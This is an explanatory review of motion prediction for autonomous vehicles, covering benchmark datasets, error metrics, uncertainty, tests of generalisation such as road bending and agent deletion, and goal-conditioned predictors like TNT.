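# Motion prediction for autonomous vehicles: generalising beyond the training data and explaining the predictions

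## The prediction task and its two difficulties

Motion prediction means forecasting where other road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent movements and the layout of the road. An autonomous vehicle needs these forecasts because braking, steering and pulling away take time, so a plan that suits the current traffic can end in a collision three seconds later. Neural networks make the most accurate forecasts on public benchmarks. But their accuracy often drops in places and situations unlike their training data, and it is hard to find out why a network produced one forecast rather than another.

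*Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with an unprotected left turn, which is a left turn across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to stop that traffic. The ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle that makes the predictions) waits in the middle of a junction while the target vehicle (the one whose future it predicts) approaches from the opposite direction. If the target vehicle goes straight on, it crosses the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle has to wait. If it turns right, it enters the same road that the ego vehicle is turning into, and the ego vehicle can follow it. Going straight and turning right are two modes, meaning distinct futures that fit the same past. Until quite late, a driver who slows down to turn leaves much the same track as one who slows down out of caution.

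Human drivers also mispredict what other drivers will do. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes a slight collision between two cars turning right, one coming out of a side road with a stop sign and the other with priority. The paper suggests that the driver from the side road may have expected the other car to go straight, and so accelerated too early.

A predictor works from tracks and a map. The vehicle's perception software supplies a track for each nearby road user, which is a list of positions, usually with heading and speed, often recorded ten times per second. The map describes individual lanes. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) represents each lane segment as a chain of short straight lines along the lane's centre. Labels record whether the segment lies inside an intersection, whether a traffic control applies to it, which way it turns, and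 which segments lead into and out of it. So for the oncoming car, the map already contains two possible paths, one straight across the junction and one bending right.

The output is a probability distribution over the future. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as

p(future states over the next T_f seconds) = f(observations over the last T_h seconds),

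where f is the prediction model. Benchmarks usually ask for something simpler than a full distribution: k paths, each with a probability, and k is most often six. For the oncoming car, those six might be three versions of going straight and three of turning right, at different speeds.

### One vehicle or several

A predictor can forecast each vehicle separately (marginal prediction) or several together (joint prediction). Suppose a second car is waiting on a side street, and its driver will pull out only if the oncoming car turns off. Marginal prediction might give the oncoming car a 50 percent chance of going straight and the waiting car a 50 percent chance of pulling out. Both figures can be correct, but multiplying them gives a 25 percent chance of a collision, even though the waiting driver would never pull out in front of a car going straight. A joint prediction would give a 50 percent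 chance that the oncoming car goes straight and the second car waits, and a 50 percent chance that the oncoming car turns off and the second car pulls out.

In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) show a recorded scene much like this one and argue that merges, lane changes and unprotected turns all call for joint prediction. To test this, they trained marginal and joint versions of a simple recurrent network and scored them on pairs of interacting vehicles. The two versions did equally well three seconds ahead. At eight seconds, the average error of the best prediction was modestly lower for the joint version, at 3.81 metres against 4.16 for the marginal one. They call the experiment preliminary. The Waymo benchmark now has a track for each kind of prediction. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the marginal track requires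 six paths with likelihoods for each vehicle, and the joint track requires six weighted joint futures for two interacting vehicles.

### The datasets

Research on motion prediction often uses five public datasets. Argoverse 1 (Chang and colleagues) has 324,557 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami. Its successor, *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), has 250,000 eleven-second scenarios from six American cities. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (Ettinger and colleagues) has more than 100,000 twenty-second scenes, also from six American cities, with labels for pairs of interacting road users. INTERACTION (Zhan and colleagues) has drone and traffic-camera recordings of roundabouts, merges and junctions in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 twenty-second scenes with raw data from six cameras, five radars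 and a lidar (a laser scanner), which makes it popular for work that starts from sensor data.

The time spans differ a good deal between datasets, so comparing scores across them is of little use. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) lists two seconds of history and three of future for Argoverse 1, five of history and six of future for Argoverse 2, and about one of history and eight of future for Waymo.

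All of the larger datasets are deliberately unrepresentative of ordinary driving. In a typical frame, most cars are parked or moving at nearly constant speed, so Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving for turns, lane changes, intersections and dense traffic, and found such cases in 320 of those hours.

### Between perception and planning

In a modular driving system, prediction sits between perception, which detects and tracks the objects around the vehicle, and planning, which chooses the ego vehicle's path. Wilson and colleagues describe forecasts as the planner's primary inputs. At the junction, the planner compares a candidate left turn with each predicted path of the oncoming car. If it stopped for every conceivable path, it would never turn, so it also needs the probability of each one.

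This one-way flow is a simplification because the ego vehicle also affects the traffic around it. If it creeps forward, the oncoming driver may slow down. Yao notes that strictly separating prediction from the planning that follows is known to make vehicles overly conservative, and that models which handle the two together have drawn more attention as a result. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually supply clean tracks, while a real vehicle has noisy ones, and that benchmarks score predictions in open loop, against a recording, without letting any vehicle act on them. A better benchmark score may therefore not lead to better driving.

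The term "end-to-end" causes some confusion because researchers use it for two different things. Lu and colleagues, who call recent end-to-end models black boxes, are referring to predictors, which are single networks that take in tracks and a map and output paths, with a separate planner downstream. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, uses the term for a whole driving system trained as one network, from camera images to steering and braking. A clearer name for this is "sensor-to-plan system". In his narrative review, Kapse makes the familiar complaint that a bad decision in such a system is hard to trace to its cause, whereas in a modular system an engineer can at least look for the module that failed.

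Motion prediction mostly remains part of sensor-to-plan systems, even though the network could learn to drive without forecasting anyone's path. According to Yao, competitive systems typically keep it as an explicit intermediate task. *DeMo++* (2025) likewise describes predicting other road users' motion as a common auxiliary task, which developers add to improve the network's understanding of the scene and make its plans safer. Some designs combine prediction and planning. *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) lists several such planners, including GenAD, which generates the ego vehicle's plan and the motion of the surrounding traffic in one model.

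*MAPLE* (2026) builds on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs actions. It represents the ego vehicle and its neighbours as latent tokens, short vectors of numbers that encode speed, acceleration, location and traffic status. MAPLE predicts the ego vehicle and the neighbours likely to interact with it together, step by step, so that each can react to the other. It predicts the paths of the remaining vehicles directly, and still has a dedicated output for motion prediction. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a broader move towards systems that optimise an imagined future of the scene and the choice of action together. These are all research systems, so they are weak evidence of what commercial fleets run. But if this trend continues, more of the forecast will be held in internal vectors, which are harder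 to check against a recording than a list of paths.

### How the scores work, and what they miss

Three error measures dominate the field. Let y(t) be the target vehicle's recorded position at time step t, let p_i(t) be its position on predicted path i, and let T be the number of future steps. Then, for k predicted paths:

minADE = the smallest value, over the k paths, of (1/T) × Σ ‖p_i(t) − y(t)‖

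minFDE = the smallest value, over the k paths, of ‖p_i(T) − y(T)‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. minADE is the average error of the best path, and minFDE is the error at the end of the best path, both in metres. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no path ends close enough to the true end point. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at two metres. The Waymo benchmark uses separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error, and these limits grow with the vehicle's speed and with how far ahead the prediction is.

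Now suppose the oncoming car continues straight at five metres per second, and the predictor has output two paths, one for each mode. Each position is given as metres forward, then metres to the car's right.

| Time | Recorded | Path A (straight) | Error of A | Path B (right turn) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5, 0) | (4.5, 0) | 0.5 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| 2 s | (10, 0) | (9, 0) | 1.0 | (7, 4) | 5 |
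| 3 s | (15, 0) | (13.5, 0) | 1.5 | (9, 8) | 10 |

Path A has an average error of 1.0 metre and a final error of 1.5 metres. Path B has an average error of 5.33 metres and a final error of 10 metres. The best-of-two scores use only path A, so minADE is 1.0 metre, minFDE is 1.5 metres, and the case counts as a hit.

Scoring only the best path makes sense because the recording contains just one future, and turning right was a sensible possibility that did not happen. If path B counted against the predictor, the safest way to score well would be to predict a path between the two modes, over the corner of the pavement, where no driver would go.

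These scores do not depend on the predicted probabilities. If the predictor gave path A a probability of 5 percent and path B 95 percent, the scores would stay the same, but a planner that relied on those probabilities would pull out in front of a car going straight. minADE would also still be 1.0 if path B went through a building instead of turning right. Scoring only the most probable path (k = 1) would reveal the error, because only path B would count and the case would be a miss.

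The gap between the two kinds of score is large. Wilson and colleagues report that BANet, the winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, had a final error of 1.36 metres for the best of its six paths and 4.61 metres with k = 1. Its miss rate was 19 percent with six paths and 60 percent with one. Some of that gap arises because several futures are possible, but a planner at the junction must act before it is clear which of the six paths is best.

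Ettinger and colleagues demonstrated the weakness by letting their best baseline model output more paths. Its minADE kept improving, since an extra path can lower minADE but never raise it. They proposed a different measure, mean average precision, borrowed from object detection. It counts at most one path per vehicle as correct, penalises confident paths that are wrong, and averages over eight kinds of movement, so that rare U-turns weigh as much as driving straight. On this measure the same model stopped improving at three paths for forecasts of three and five seconds, and at six paths for eight seconds. The Argoverse 2 leaderboard ranks entries by brier-minFDE, a version of minFDE that also takes the probability of the best path into account. Many papers still lead with minADE and minFDE, which don't measure how good the probabilities are.

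### Confident and wrong in unfamiliar places

Most predictors learn by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise

Σ log p(recorded path | scene, θ)

over all the scenes in the training set, so that the paths drivers really took become as probable as possible. Nothing in this sum refers to scenes outside the training set. Lu and colleagues point out that the method assumes training and test data with similar statistics, and that it can yield overconfident predictions when road geometry or traffic conditions change.

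Shortcuts are part of the explanation. In a hypothetical training city, cars that slow below 20 km/h before a junction nearly always turn right, because drivers going straight have no reason to slow down. A network can predict very well there from speed alone. In a city with raised pedestrian crossings, where everybody slows down, the same network may give an oncoming car a 95 percent chance of turning right. The link between slowing and turning depended on conditions in the first city, but using it produced a high likelihood in training, and a test set from that city would not have revealed the problem. Shortcuts can also come from the recording process. Yao notes that sensors and processing software leave artefacts in recorded tracks, that these artefacts vary between recording set-ups, and that models lose accuracy when they change.

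The other part is that training returns a single value for each weight, which statisticians call a point estimate. A large network can usually fit the same data with many different settings of its weights. Their predictions agree on familiar scenes, where the data constrains them, but may differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. Training keeps only one setting, so this disagreement is lost. The path probabilities also have to add up to one, so a network with six output paths cannot indicate that none of them is reliable. It will sometimes spread its probabilities widely on unfamiliar scenes instead of being overconfident, but nothing in the training makes it do so.

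More data helps up to a point. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, which is a reason to record in both cities. Lu and colleagues accept that bigger models and broader datasets reduce the accuracy lost outside the training data, but warn that collecting the data and training the models can become prohibitively expensive. No dataset will cover every junction, so each model should be tested to measure how much accuracy it loses outside its training data.

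Motion prediction involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the drivers' behaviour itself. If half the drivers approaching a junction go straight and half turn right, and their tracks look identical until then, no amount of data will show which way the next driver will go. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A forecast of 50 percent straight and 50 percent right can reflect either kind.

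Training several networks on the same data is one way to tell them apart. If each of two networks gives 50–50, the uncertainty is aleatoric as far as they can show. If one gives 95–5 and the other 5–95, their average is again 50–50, but now for a different reason: each is nearly sure, and they contradict each other. In terms of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits,

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual networks + disagreement between them.

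The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. In the first, all of it is aleatoric. In the second, each network's own prediction has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic, because they come from the disagreement between the networks. A Bayesian model applies the same idea to its own parameters by keeping a probability distribution over their values instead of a single estimate.

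If every network has learned the same shortcut, they will all make similar wrong predictions, and the epistemic uncertainty will look small when it should be large. The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model's inputs. The Argoverse 2 tracks record location, heading, velocity and category, but not turn signals. For a model with only those inputs, much of the uncertainty about the oncoming car is aleatoric, although seeing its turn signal might resolve it.

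### Predictions without reasons

The second difficulty, explaining a prediction, would remain even if a predictor were used only in the city where its training data was collected. An engineer may want to know why it gives an oncoming car a 95 percent chance of turning right. The network summarises the tracks and the map as thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the network only to make its predicted paths accurate, so no single number has to stand for "this car is slowing down" or "this lane only goes right". In an ordinary network layer, one could even shuffle the numbers, reorder the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same forecast. Models with latent variables (unobserved quantities that help to explain the motion, such as a driver's intention) are not automatically easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues observe that the latent space in most of them has no direct interpretation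 either.

One response is to build a model that is interpretable by design, so that at least one of its intermediate quantities has a meaning people can check. Lu and colleagues' model first predicts a probability distribution over goals, which are the positions the target vehicle may have reached at the end of the prediction period, and then predicts the paths. An engineer can draw that distribution on a map of the junction and see one patch of probability on the road straight ahead and another on the road to the right. This is useful but only a partial explanation, because the drawing shows where the model expects the vehicle to be but not which features of the scene led to that prediction.

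The alternative is to train whatever network predicts best and explain it afterwards. *RetroMotion* (2025) includes this sort of analysis, examining the shapes of the probability densities that a trained predictor has learned and how far its internal features have collapsed into a few directions. Explaining afterwards puts no restriction on the design, so it need not reduce accuracy. But because the explanation is produced separately from the prediction, it can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without identifying what produced the prediction. A method might highlight the right-turn lane on the map as the reason for the 95 percent when the network had in fact relied on the car's speed. The engineer would find that explanation sensible and would not discover the shortcut.

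## Designing a test of generalisation

A test of generalisation starts with a guess about how driving conditions will differ from those in the training data. Suppose a developer has trained a predictor in one city and wants to run vehicles in another, where drivers slow down for raised pedestrian crossings without intending to turn. The test set needs recordings from junctions with such crossings, and the training set must contain no such recordings. Wang and colleagues list unfamiliar road geometry, different traffic density, other driving norms and new regulations among the changes a self-driving car may meet. A predictor that works well under one of these changes may still fail under another, so each needs its own test.

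After naming the shift, the developer splits the recordings so that only the test set contains it, decides what to compare the resulting error with, and runs some simple predictors to see how hard the test set is. If no recording contains the shift, the developer can alter existing recordings to introduce it. Research groups carry out these steps in different ways, and *ControlledShifts* (2026) is a recent attempt to standardise them.

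### Splitting the data

Researchers usually split recordings at random into training and test sets, which measures in-distribution accuracy. To test generalisation, they instead group the recordings by road type, city or dataset and hold out whole groups for testing.

INTERACTION suits a split by road type because it covers roundabouts, merges and junctions. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) trained predictors on some INTERACTION driving scenarios and tested them on others, recorded at different locations. One predictor, the Motion Transformer (MTR), a neural network that many later papers use as a baseline, had an average error over three seconds of 0.14 metres on the familiar scenarios and 0.42 metres on the new ones.

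nuScenes is convenient for a split by city because its scenes come from Boston and Singapore, though its standard split mixes the two. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains SparseDrive, a sensor-to-plan system, on Boston alone. The error of its planned path was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, while its collision rate rose from 0.01 percent to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent. These figures measure the ego vehicle's plan, not its forecasts of other vehicles. Traffic in Singapore also keeps to the left, so performance would probably drop less between Boston and another American city.

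Splitting by dataset changes more things at once. Yao trained models on a harmonised version of Argoverse 2 and tested them on a matching version of Waymo's data, then repeated the test in the other direction. One model trained on Argoverse 2 had its displacement error rise by 0.279 metres, or 61.5 percent, when tested on Waymo scenes, and some models changed rank. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes similar zero-shot tests, from nuPlan (another driving dataset) to nuScenes and from Waymo to nuPlan. According to the paper, Waymo's data has more turning and less straight driving than the other two. Cities, sensors and tracking software also differ between datasets, so a large rise in error shows that the model does not transfer but does little to explain why.

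### Two ways to measure the loss

A final error of 1.6 metres in a new city means little by itself. The developer can compare it with the model's own error in the city where it was trained, or with the error of a model of the same design trained on data from the new city. Call the results the drop and the gap:

drop = error in the new city − the same model's error in its training city

gap = error in the new city − error there of a model trained there

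The two can disagree sharply. The figures in this invented example are minFDE in metres. City A has a regular street grid, and city B has winding streets and roundabouts.

| | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in A | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Trained in B | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The model from city A has a drop of 0.6 metres in city B, which is 60 percent of its error at home. But a model trained in B does only slightly better there, at 1.5 metres, so the gap is only 0.1 metres, or 7 percent. The drop is large mainly because city B is harder to predict. The model from city B looks excellent if judged by its drop, because its error falls by 0.1 metres when it is tested in A. But its gap is 0.4 metres, or 40 percent, so it has missed much of what a local model would have learned. The drop doesn't show this because the streets in A are easier to predict.

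The gap is usually the better measure of generalisation because it accounts for how difficult the new place is. It also gives the developer a rough idea of how much local data would help, but measuring it requires collecting enough of that data to train the reference model. *CityGen* (2026) does something close to this for detection, segmentation and planning, using data that nuScenes already has from Singapore and Boston. It trains one model on Singapore, tests it on Boston, and uses a model trained on both cities as an approximate upper bound. The model trained on both cities has more data as well as local data, so part of any gap may come from the size of its training set.

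Published results can look quite different depending on the measure. In the INTERACTION test, Ahmadi and colleagues compared MTR with their own model, CRiTIC, which tries to identify the vehicles that influence the target and ignore the others. Both had a final error of 1.07 metres in the new scenarios. Compared with the familiar scenarios, error rose by 0.73 metres for MTR and only 0.56 for CRiTIC, but that is because CRiTIC had done worse on the familiar ones (0.51 metres against 0.34). Measured against any common reference, the two increases would be identical. The paper's main claim, up to 29 percent better cross-domain performance, refers to a smaller rise in average error. For someone choosing between the models for those new roads, the more relevant figure is the average error itself, which was 7 percent lower for CRiTIC (0.39 metres against 0.42).

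### Simple baselines

A constant-velocity baseline assumes that the target vehicle will keep its present speed and heading. It has no trained weights, so it cannot overfit to a city. If its error rises from 3.0 metres in one city to 4.5 in another, vehicles in the second city turn, brake and accelerate more, which probably explains some of a neural network's loss of accuracy there. The baseline also sets a minimum standard, since a network that does worse than constant velocity in a new place should not be used there.

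The error of a constant-velocity baseline is a crude measure of difficulty. The baseline fails on a long bend, which should be easy for a predictor that uses the map, so it is worth the small effort to add a second baseline that follows the lane's centre line at a plausible speed. When the network does badly and the lane follower does well, the likely fault is in how the network uses the map.

### Unseen combinations of familiar elements

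Some failures occur when familiar elements appear in a new combination. A training set may contain many cars slowing for a stop sign on an empty road and many fast cars with a cyclist crossing in front of them, but no car slowing for a stop sign while a cyclist crosses. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) uses Waymo's data to build a test for such cases. The idea comes from image labelling, where researchers test whether a model that has learned objects and attributes separately can label a new pairing.

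Their method describes each road user's situation by an ego context and a social context. "Ego" here means the road user whose path the model predicts, not the autonomous vehicle. The ego context covers that road user's speed, acceleration and path curvature, its lane, whether it keeps to the speed limit, and how far it is from stop signs, crossings, traffic lights and speed bumps. The social context covers traffic density and the closest other road users in various positions, such as ahead, behind or crossing from the left. It includes how fast each is closing in, and the time gap between its arrival and the ego's at the point where their paths meet. All these features come from the observed history, so the split does not use information about the future.

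This gives 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces each set to 16 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, which makes 121 possible pairs for each type of road user.

To decide which pairs to hold out, Stoler and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a classical method that estimates an object's motion from a noisy track and extrapolates it, much like a constant-velocity baseline. They computed its error two, four and six seconds ahead and held out the contexts where this error was highest. There are two versions of the test:

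- In the closed-world setting, every ego context and every social context in the test set also occurs in training, but never in that pairing.
- In the open-world setting, at least one of the two is missing from training altogether. In the example above, the model would never have seen a crossing cyclist.

They trained a small version of MTR, with about 2.5 million parameters, on a sample of roughly 500,000 tracks. They then tried to improve it by adding a group of small sub-networks, which the model mixes in different proportions depending on the ego and social features, and an extra output that predicts how large the Kalman filter's error would be. The table gives the final error of the best of six paths, in metres.

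| Setting | Model | Familiar pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 |
| Closed-world | MTR with both additions | 4.41 | 4.84 |
| Open-world | MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Open-world | MTR with both additions | 4.28 | 5.01 |

Plain MTR's error, averaged over minADE, minFDE and brier-minFDE, was 5.0 percent higher on unseen pairs in the closed-world setting and 14.7 percent higher in the open-world setting. With both additions, the reported increases were 2.8 and 11.5 percent. In the closed-world setting, MTR's average error (minADE) changed by only 0.2 percent while its final error (minFDE) rose by 7.8 percent, so most of the added error came late in the eight-second forecast.

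The held-out cases are about 20 percent harder for the Kalman filter than the familiar ones, so some of the loss could come from difficulty rather than novelty. Stoler and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the scores over classes of difficulty. This increase in difficulty is about the same in both settings, which supports their view that the much larger open-world loss comes from the missing contexts. But they did not train a reference model on the held-out pairs, so the gap between the tested models and such a model remains unknown.

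The improvement is smaller than it first appears, because the 2.8 and 11.5 percent figures come from comparing the improved model's error on unseen pairs with plain MTR's error on familiar ones. Averaging the same three scores, but with the improved model's own scores on familiar pairs as the baseline, gives a drop of about 7 percent in the closed-world setting and 13 percent in the open-world one. Measured this way, the closed-world drop grew from 5 to 7 percent, because the additions helped more on familiar pairs than on unseen ones. For a developer, the gain is a final error about 3 percent lower on unseen pairs in both settings.

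### Bending the road

Recordings of rare situations are hard to come by, so some researchers alter ordinary ones. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the road ahead of the target vehicle. Let x be the distance ahead of the vehicle and y the distance to the side. Their method moves each map point from (x, y) to

(x, y + f(x − b)),

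where f is zero for negative values and b is five metres. The road therefore stays as it was up to five metres ahead and bends after that. One choice of f gives a single turn, another two turns in opposite directions, and a third a rippling road. One of their example ripples swings the road 12 metres to the side and back again over about 59 metres.

A bend is a fair test only if the car could get round it at its recorded speed. The method therefore limits the speed to √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (set to 0.7), g is gravitational acceleration and R is the radius of the sharpest bend. For a 20-metre radius, the limit is about 42 km/h. If the recorded car was going faster, the method reduces its speed in the past track. It then tries up to 60 versions of the bend and keeps the one with the most predicted points off the road.

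On the original Argoverse scenes, three neural predictors left the road in one or two percent of cases. On the altered scenes, LaneGCN did so in 66 percent, WIMP in 63 percent and DATF in 82 percent. A rule-based predictor that follows the lane's centre stayed on the road throughout. The researchers suggest that in most training scenes the past track is enough to predict the future path, so the networks could perform well with little use of the map. This would be a shortcut like predicting a turn from speed alone.

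Bahari and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that roads like these could exist. They argue that the rule-based predictor's perfect record shows that a car could drive them. They also searched 20,000 random map squares from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places resembling the altered scenes, and found real locations where the network failed too. This shows that such roads exist, but the paper gives only examples and no failure rate for the real locations. The 66 percent is also a worst-case figure. It is the share of scenes with at least one altered version that makes LaneGCN fail, not the share of bends on which it fails.

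The researchers then fine-tuned LaneGCN on a mixture of original and altered scenes, which reduced its failures from 66 to 46 percent without changing its error on the original scenes. However, this improvement was on the same kinds of bend that were in the fine-tuning data.

These experiments used models from around 2020, but newer models still have the problem. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) runs the same kind of test on Wayformer, a transformer-based predictor, and reports that its off-road score on Argoverse 2 rises from 0.68 to 4.16. Adding a training penalty for leaving the road lowers the second figure to 1.69. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the three kinds of bend at various strengths to 100 Argoverse 2 scenes. HPTR, another neural predictor, left the road in 66 percent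 of its paths, compared with 1.0 percent for the paper's own model, which uses the road's boundaries to guide its paths. This design nearly guarantees that the paths stay on the road, so we can no longer learn much from this test about how well the model generalises, and the model might still choose the wrong exit at a junction.

### Deleting irrelevant vehicles

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, kept the road unchanged and removed other road users. In their test, the model predicts the path of the vehicle that made the recording, because that vehicle's cameras and laser scanner provide the only view of the scene. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the driver. A road user counted as relevant ("causal" in the paper) if at least one person marked it, which makes the test less likely to delete something important. On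 average, 13 percent of the road users in a scene were relevant. Deleting all the others should not change the driver's behaviour, so the recorded path is still the right answer and a good model's prediction should hardly change.

Average errors barely changed. The minADE of MultiPath++, a leading predictor at the time, rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But predictions changed considerably in individual scenes, and they improved in 43 percent of them, which cancelled out much of the harm elsewhere. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in error across scenes. For MultiPath++ this was 0.141 metres, or 37.5 percent of its original error, and across all the models they tested it ranged from 25 to 38 percent. The error changed by less than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but by as much as eight metres in a few.

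Here too, the altered scenes may be unnatural, since a city street with nine tenths of its traffic missing is rare in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues accept this as one possible explanation, and one of their own experiments supports it. When they removed only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. They still argue that these scenes are closer to the original data than a new city or different weather would be, so failing on them is a more immediate concern. Emptiness alone also does not obviously explain another of their findings, that some predictions broke the map's rules once the other vehicles were removed. This suggests that the model had been using the traffic to infer where the road was.

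Later models do better, though they are hard to compare. Ahmadi and colleagues report a change of 21.5 percent for MTR and 9.9 percent for CRiTIC. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.7 percent for MTR and 17.0 percent for EDA, a newer predictor. The two MTR figures differ by a factor of 1.7, so training details matter, and a new model needs a baseline trained in the same way.

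Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model can also get a perfect score by ignoring all other traffic. CRiTIC can be adjusted to consider more or less of the traffic. At its most restrictive reported setting, which gave the 9.9 percent, its original error was 0.389 metres, compared with 0.339 metres for MTR. A looser setting gave 16.0 percent and an error of 0.362 metres. To detect models that ignore traffic, a test can also delete the relevant vehicles and check that the predictions change. When Jost and colleagues did this, the predictions changed by 61.7 percent for MTR and 72.7 percent for EDA.

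### How a test can mislead

Leakage makes a model look better than it is. Waymo's 9.1-second examples are overlapping windows from 20-second recordings. Windows starting at zero and five seconds share more than four seconds of driving, so if a developer re-splits the examples at random, the answer to a test case may be in the training set. Splitting by whole recordings prevents this. *LongComp* splits by individual road user, because two cars in one scene may be in very different situations, but the same scene can then supply both training and test cases. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), which concerns drivers approaching traffic lights, notes that a random split may also put the same driver in both sets, and adds a test that holds out one driver at a time. A less obvious leak occurs when a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on the test set. Stoler and colleagues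 avoided this by using only familiar data to choose between versions.

Prediction periods differ between datasets, so a test across datasets usually cuts them all to the shortest one. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) compares 24 datasets this way, using three-second predictions. This makes the scores comparable but discards the later seconds, where much of the loss of accuracy may occur. The developer also has to compute the scores the same way for every dataset. In Jost and colleagues' work, the nuScenes scores measure error at six seconds, while the Waymo scores are averages over several periods, such as three, five and eight seconds.

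Map formats also need to match across datasets. If one dataset places points every half metre along a lane and another every two metres, the network receives different inputs for identical roads, and its error may rise because of the format rather than any difference in driving. Stoler and colleagues convert their maps to a common format with points at a fixed spacing. A developer can check for the problem by converting some of the training city's maps to the other format and testing the model on those, since any increase in error would come from the format.

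Results also depend on chance, because training the same network twice with different random starting values gives somewhat different models. Jost and colleagues trained each model several times. When they deleted the relevant vehicles, MTR's predictions changed by 61.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. A modified version changed by 58.1 percent, which is close enough that a single run of each could have reversed the order.

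Finally, averages hide rare failures. If a predictor is wrong by one metre in 990 of 1,000 cases and by 20 metres in the other ten, its average error is 1.19 metres. A second predictor that is wrong by 1.3 metres in every case has a higher average error but would be much safer to drive with. When Bahari and colleagues fine-tuned LaneGCN, it became far less likely to leave a bending road, but its average and final errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 metres. A useful test report therefore includes the share of cases with very large errors and separate scores for each type of manoeuvre, next to the average. Finding out whether a particular large error would have caused a crash requires a closed-loop test.

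## Predicting the goal first and the path second

When Bahari and colleagues bent the road ahead of a car, several neural predictors predicted that the car would leave the road, while a simple lane follower kept it on. Those networks could output any path, so their design did not force them to use the map. Goal-conditioned prediction gives the map a larger role, because the predictor first chooses a goal, usually from points on mapped lanes, and then predicts the path to it.

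### Splitting the forecast in two

Let x be the scene (the tracks and the map), s a future path and g a goal. By the product rule, the probability that a vehicle has goal g and takes path s is p(g | x) × p(s | g, x). Every vehicle ends up somewhere, so adding this up over all goals gives the probability of the path:

p(s | x) = Σ p(g | x) × p(s | g, x)

Suppose the oncoming car at the junction has a 60 percent chance of ending up on the road straight ahead. If half the drivers who end up there keep a steady speed, the path straight ahead at a steady speed has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 percent.

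The formula holds for any distribution, so assumptions about drivers enter only when a model simplifies one of the two factors. *TNT* (2020), a paper from Waymo and Google Research that later goal-based predictors build on, separates uncertainty about the driver's intent (turning or going straight) from uncertainty about control (how the driver steers and brakes on the way). It assumes that the goal captures nearly all of the uncertainty about intent, so once the goal is fixed, one typical path with some spread around it should be enough.

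The paper tests the assumption that one path per goal is enough by replacing the single path with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that can generate several paths to the same goal. With ten paths per goal, the average error of the best of six final predictions fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 metres. This supports the assumption for Argoverse, where predictions run for three seconds. Over the eight seconds of the Waymo benchmark, a car has time to stop for a pedestrian and set off again, so one path per goal is less likely to be enough. The paper suggests predicting intermediate goals when predicting over longer periods.

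### From a thousand candidates to six paths

TNT starts by placing candidate goals along the centre lines of nearby lanes, at least one per metre and about 1,000 in total. Placing candidates one metre apart instead of five reduced the final error on Argoverse from 1.55 metres to 1.29 metres, but placing them half a metre apart brought no further improvement. Pedestrians don't keep to lanes, so TNT places their candidate goals on a square grid around them. *Goal-GAN* (Dendorfer, Ošep and Leal-Taixé, 2020) similarly uses the cells of an overhead image as possible goals for pedestrians.

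A small network then gives each candidate i a score f_i, and the scores become probabilities:

p(candidate i) = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j)

With three candidates, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 67, 24 and 9 percent. In training, the correct answer is the candidate nearest to where the vehicle ended up. The network also predicts an offset, a small shift of each candidate forwards or sideways, because the true end point rarely falls exactly on a candidate. The offset reduced the final error of the best of 50 goals from 0.69 to 0.53 metres. TNT keeps the 50 most probable goals.

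A second small network takes the scene and one goal and outputs the whole path to that goal. During training it receives the true end point instead of a predicted one, so that it can learn to predict paths before the first network has learned to predict goals.

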